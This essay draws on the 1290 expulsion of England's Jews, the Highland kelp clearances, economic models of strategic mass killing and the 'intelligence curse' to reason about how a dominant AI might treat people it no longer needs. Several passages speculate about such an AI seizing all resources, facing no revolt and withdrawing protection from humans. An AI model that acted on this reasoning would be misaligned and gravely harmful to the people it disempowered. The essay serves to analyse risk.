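Barzel thinks the king lost his reason to protect Jewish lenders once other lenders could replace them. Italians began lending in England in the 1220s and were prominent by the middle of the century, while the ruinous tallages started around 1240. Competition would have reduced the interest Jews could charge and therefore what the king could tax. This is what stationary bandit theory predicts, but Barzel himself calls the evidence "rather spotty", and he can't explain why the Italians were safe from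 the king when the Jews were not. Koyama adds that the Italians lent to a tiny elite, so they did not directly replace the lenders that knights and townspeople used.

Confiscation is also a poor explanation for the expulsion itself. Edward took over bonds worth about £20,000 but never collected most of them, and Koyama thinks he could still have gotten more by taxing the Jews than he got by seizing their property.

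Koyama focuses instead on what Parliament paid Edward. He returned from France in 1289 owing one Italian bank £110,000. Parliament then granted him a tax assessed at £116,346, the largest any medieval English king received, and one of its conditions was a final end to Jewish lending. The knights in Parliament resented the lenders and the courtiers who bought up their debts. But Edward was known for breaking promises once he had his tax, and in 1285 he had openly considered making Jewish lending legal again. Expelling the lenders made it very hard for him to break this promise. The National Archives' *Jews in England 1290* likewise describes the expulsion as a concession he made in return for the tax. No record of the debates survives, so historians have to infer the terms of the bargain.

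England's Jews would have needed almost 39 years at £3,000 a year to raise as much as that one tax. Edward could therefore have gained by expelling them even if his father had never ruined them. A ruler who protects people only for their revenue may abandon them if someone else offers more. Olson's theory omits this danger because it has one ruler and one set of subjects.

Koyama's account still doesn't explain why Parliament cared so much. According to a review in Reviews in History, the historian Robin Mundill found in *England's Jewish Solution* that Jewish businessmen were doing well in the 1280s by paying in advance for grain and wool. If he is right, they were becoming worth taxing again when Edward expelled them, which counts against the revenue theory. Mundill believes Edward acted mainly from religious conviction after failing to convert them. Edward had already expelled the Jews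 of Gascony, his duchy in France, in 1287, and seems to have made little money from it.

Koyama replies that hostility to Jews was much older than 1290 and can't explain the date. That is fair, but hostility may explain why Parliament would pay for an expulsion. The University of Oxford's *Why were the Jews expelled from England in 1290?* combines the causes. It describes how hatred grew over a long period, fed by false stories that Jews murdered Christian children, and then how the king needed money. This account seems the most likely. Edward gave up little revenue by expelling the Jews, but the expulsion happened because people wanted them gone.

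### Kelp on the Highland estates

Landlords in the Scottish Highlands changed their minds about their tenants within a lifetime, and hatred was not the main reason. Warde's *Tiree* traces the trade in kelp on a Hebridean island that belonged to the dukes of Argyll. Kelp then meant the ash of burnt seaweed, which supplied alkali to makers of soap, glass and linen. A ton sold for about £2 around 1750, £10 by about 1800 and £20 in 1810, after import duties and war had cut the supply of foreign substitutes.

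From 1771 the fifth duke had been trying to replace small tenants on Tiree with a few large farms, and had considered emigration or fishing villages for everyone left over. Around 1790 he realised that small tenants who made kelp could pay him more than large farms would. He reversed his policy and moved people to crofts near the shore, which were smallholdings with secure tenure but too small to feed a family without other work.

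Tiree paid £852 in rent from barley and whisky in 1770–71, and £2,606, entirely in kelp, in 1805–06. The people who cut the seaweed, sometimes at midnight with waves washing over them, earned hardly more per ton than before. The duke and the merchants seem to have taken nearly all the gain from the higher price of kelp, as a ruler can when his subjects have few other ways to pay rent.

At its height the industry employed around 10,000 families across Scotland, according to the magazine The Past. They made about 20,000 tons a year, worth £40 per family at 1810 prices.

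Landlords did not want to lose such workers. Between 1801 and 1803, 23 ships carried 5,391 Highland emigrants to America. Highland landowners pressed for the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which limited how many people a ship could take and required it to carry more food. Conditions on the ships were bad enough to justify a law, but this one also raised the fare above what many poor families could afford. Critics said at the time that its real purpose was to keep workers for the kelp industry.

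The price of kelp then fell to just over £9 a ton in 1823 and £3 13s in 1828, when it worked out to about £7 for each of those 10,000 families. Parliament had cut the duties on foreign alkali, and factories in Liverpool were making soda from salt. Half the adults on Tiree had once worked at kelp in the season, but the island made none after 1837.

Landlords who had opposed emigration now asked the government to help pay for it. Many cleared tenants off land that sheep farmers would rent for more. In 1851 John Gordon of Cluny, who owned South Uist and Barra, shipped about 1,700 people to Canada, some of them by force. James Matheson sent about 2,300 from Lewis between 1851 and 1855. From 1852 a charitable society sent about 5,000 more Highlanders to Australia, with landlords paying part of the cost.

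The theory fits this case well, but the timing shows that the loss of kelp income was only part of the cause. The largest removals followed the potato blight of 1846, more than twenty years after the price of kelp collapsed. By then landlords had lost the kelp income and also faced the cost of keeping hungry tenants alive, partly because a law of 1845 had strengthened the duty to relieve the poor. Landlords had already cleared inland farms for sheep during the kelp boom, but they moved those people to the coast, where they could make kelp, instead of overseas.

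Some landlords also acted against their own interest. Norman MacLeod of Dunvegan, on Skye, spent so much feeding people during the famine that he ruined himself and took a job as a clerk in London.

The boom had made the tenants' position worse in one way, because the crofts drew more people onto Tiree and kept them on plots that couldn't support them without kelp. They would probably have been safer in 1830 if the duke had never found them so useful. An AI might put people in a similar position if it moved them to wherever it needed their work and fed them from its own stores, because they would be unable to feed themselves when it stopped needing them.

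### When a ruler gains from killing

Some governments have killed the people they had no use for, rather than removing them as Edward and the landlords did. *Strategic Mass Killings* (2015), by the economists Joan Esteban, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner, studies this choice. It counts about fifty large episodes of mass killing and forced displacement since the Second World War, and notes that the perpetrators usually planned them carefully and did not need them to win a war.

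The model has two groups who must share a country's wealth. Some of the wealth comes from natural resources, which earn the same however many people are alive, and the rest comes from people's work. A larger group can expect a larger share. A group in power can therefore raise its own share by killing members of the other group, but it also loses whatever it would have gained from the victims' work.

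Shared oil income can give rulers a reason to kill their subjects, while tax on the subjects' earnings gives them a reason not to. Suppose the ruling group has 60 members, the other group has 40, and they divide 1,000 units of oil income a year in proportion to population. The rulers get 600. If they kill 20 of the others, they make up 60 of the remaining 80 people and get 750, a gain of 150. If each victim would also have paid the rulers 5 units a year out of earnings, the rulers lose 100 in tax and still come out 50 ahead. If each would have paid 10, the rulers lose 200 and end up 50 worse off than if they had killed no one.

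So the incentive to kill is strongest where resources are rich and labour produces little. Esteban and his co-authors report that data on countries and on ethnic groups fit the model. This supports Olson's view that productive people are safer, but not very firmly, because fifty episodes are few when countries differ in so many ways. Low productivity often goes with weak courts, recent wars and insecure governments, any of which could make massacres more likely. War also shrinks farming and industry faster than oil production, so a country can look dependent on resources because violence has already begun.

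The model also suggests that promising a share of the wealth to a group that can't defend itself can endanger the group. Rwanda's government signed a power-sharing agreement in August 1993, and eight months later extremists within the regime began a genocide. Ideology and fear were major causes, and the prospect of sharing power probably was one too.

A dominant AI would differ from the rulers in this model because it owes nobody a share. It could take all 1,000 units from the oil while everyone stayed alive, so killing people would not increase its oil income. It would gain from killing them only if they occupied or used up something it wanted. The model applies more directly to a world where humans own the AIs and have promised everyone an equal share of the profits, because each owner would receive more if there were fewer people to pay. This incentive is a good reason to back such payments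 with strong courts rather than to oppose them.

### The intelligence curse

Oil can also make a government indifferent to its people without making it murderous. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that advanced AI will have this effect almost everywhere. In their view, states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that lives on taxes from its people's work gains from building schools and keeping courts honest, while one that lives on oil needs only enough roads and workers to get the oil out.

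Economists call the poor record of many resource-rich countries the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse" to be stronger, because governments funded by oil still need people as soldiers, officials and oil workers, and AI might replace all of them. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives a far-sighted ruler some reason to develop other industries that need educated workers, while AI would give him no such reason.

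Somebody has to pay even for jobs that people want a human to do, such as teaching. If educated people no longer earn anything for the state, it has less reason to fund schools, and parents without wages can't pay for them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without human workers, citizens and customers. As AI takes over those roles one at a time, people could lose their influence even if no AI tried to seize power. Each loss makes the next harder to resist. For instance, if income moves from wages to companies run by AI, those companies can spend more on shaping laws while voters have less to bargain with.

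Both works describe how people might lose their protection while humans are still formally in charge. Neither process requires a dominant AI, though either could end with one.

Some of the evidence for the comparison with oil is weaker than it looks. Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It has about $24 trillion worth of unmined minerals, yet almost three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But unmined minerals earn a government nothing, and decades of war would have made the country poor anyway.

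### Why some oil states look after their people

Drago and Laine take a better comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. The two rulers had about the same need for their people's taxes but behaved very differently. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

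Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, he faced a left-wing rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar. He fought the rebels and also built roads, clinics and schools. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king responded similarly, announcing about $130 billion of new spending on things like housing and jobs. The president of Equatorial Guinea has probably had more to fear from plots by people close to him than from a mass movement.

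A ruler may find it profitable to buy off people who produce nothing for him. Suppose a revolt would cost him 1,000 units and has a 5% chance of happening each year. If spending 30 units a year on welfare cuts the chance to 1%, it saves him an average of 40 units a year, so the spending is worthwhile. But if surveillance and armed drones have already cut the chance to 1%, welfare can save him at most 10 units a year, and he does better to stop. Drago and Laine make this point without the numbers. They also doubt that such bargains last, since a ruler can go back to repression once the threat has passed. A dominant AI by definition faces no chance of a successful revolt, so it would pay nothing to prevent one.

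The Gulf monarchies have long been generous, even in years when nobody threatened them, so fear alone probably doesn't explain it. Their ruling families present themselves as patrons of their people and guardians of their religion, and they would lose some of their claim to rule if citizens went hungry. They may also care somewhat about their people. Where oil or gas income is very large and citizens are few, even a little goodwill can be enough for rulers to fund a comfortable welfare state. Equatorial Guinea has few people too, so wealth per citizen can't be the whole explanation, but it would matter a lot for an AI. An extremely rich AI that cared about humans even slightly might treat them well, though it would then not be a dominant AI in the sense used here.

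The Gulf states' treatment of foreigners supports the idea that belonging matters. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, roughly nine residents in ten are foreigners, who do most of the work in private companies and usually have to leave if they lose their jobs. Citizens, many of whom hold undemanding government posts, receive generous benefits and can stay for life. Olson's theory would predict the reverse if rulers cared only about output. Citizens keep their place because the rulers regard them as their own people, and humans could hardly count on a dominant AI to see them that way.

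Norway, by contrast, spends heavily on people who can't work, and its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. But it is a weak example of a state that doesn't need its people, because oil brings in only about 30% of government revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norway was also a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil, so voters already controlled the government when the money arrived. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic did not.

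Good institutions therefore seem to be the most reliable protection for people a government doesn't need to tax. They work because judges, soldiers and officials would refuse to obey a leader who ignored an election, or at least he can't be sure they would obey. A dominant AI wouldn't depend on human soldiers and officials who might refuse its orders.

### What human rulers can show about an AI

All of these rulers needed some people even when they had no use for others. Edward expelled the Jews because he needed Parliament's money, and the Highland landlords needed sheep farmers to rent the land. Even the president of Equatorial Guinea needs soldiers. We know of no ruler in history who could do without everybody, so we have no direct evidence of how one would behave. But these cases do show that rulers can withdraw their protection from a group that has become unprofitable, which is more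 useful for predicting how an AI that needs fewer people every year might behave.

Cases that writers chose because they ended badly also can't show how often rulers stop protecting people who no longer bring in revenue. States have gone on supporting many people who brought in no revenue, including the citizens of the Gulf monarchies and a much larger group, pensioners in democracies. To estimate that frequency, researchers would have to start with every group that lost its economic value and see what became of it. Nobody seems to have done this for rulers in general.

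Human motives made some of these outcomes worse for the subjects and others better. Hatred made the expulsion of 1290 attractive to people who gained little money from it, while pity led MacLeod to feed tenants who could not repay him. An AI that gave no weight to human welfare would presumably have neither motive, so it would not persecute people it could tax or ruin itself to feed those who could not repay it. The historical record could therefore lead us to overestimate or underestimate the danger from such an AI.

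We also shouldn't assume that an AI would wait as long as these rulers and landlords did. Fifteen years passed between the end of legal Jewish lending and the expulsion, and more than twenty between the collapse of kelp prices and the largest clearances. They waited partly because of custom, law and the hope that revenue would recover. A well-informed AI might see much sooner that revenue wouldn't recover.

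Unlike people under a dominant AI, the people these rulers removed at least had somewhere to go. The Highlanders went mostly to Canada and Australia. Many of England's Jews probably went to France, which expelled its own Jews sixteen years later.
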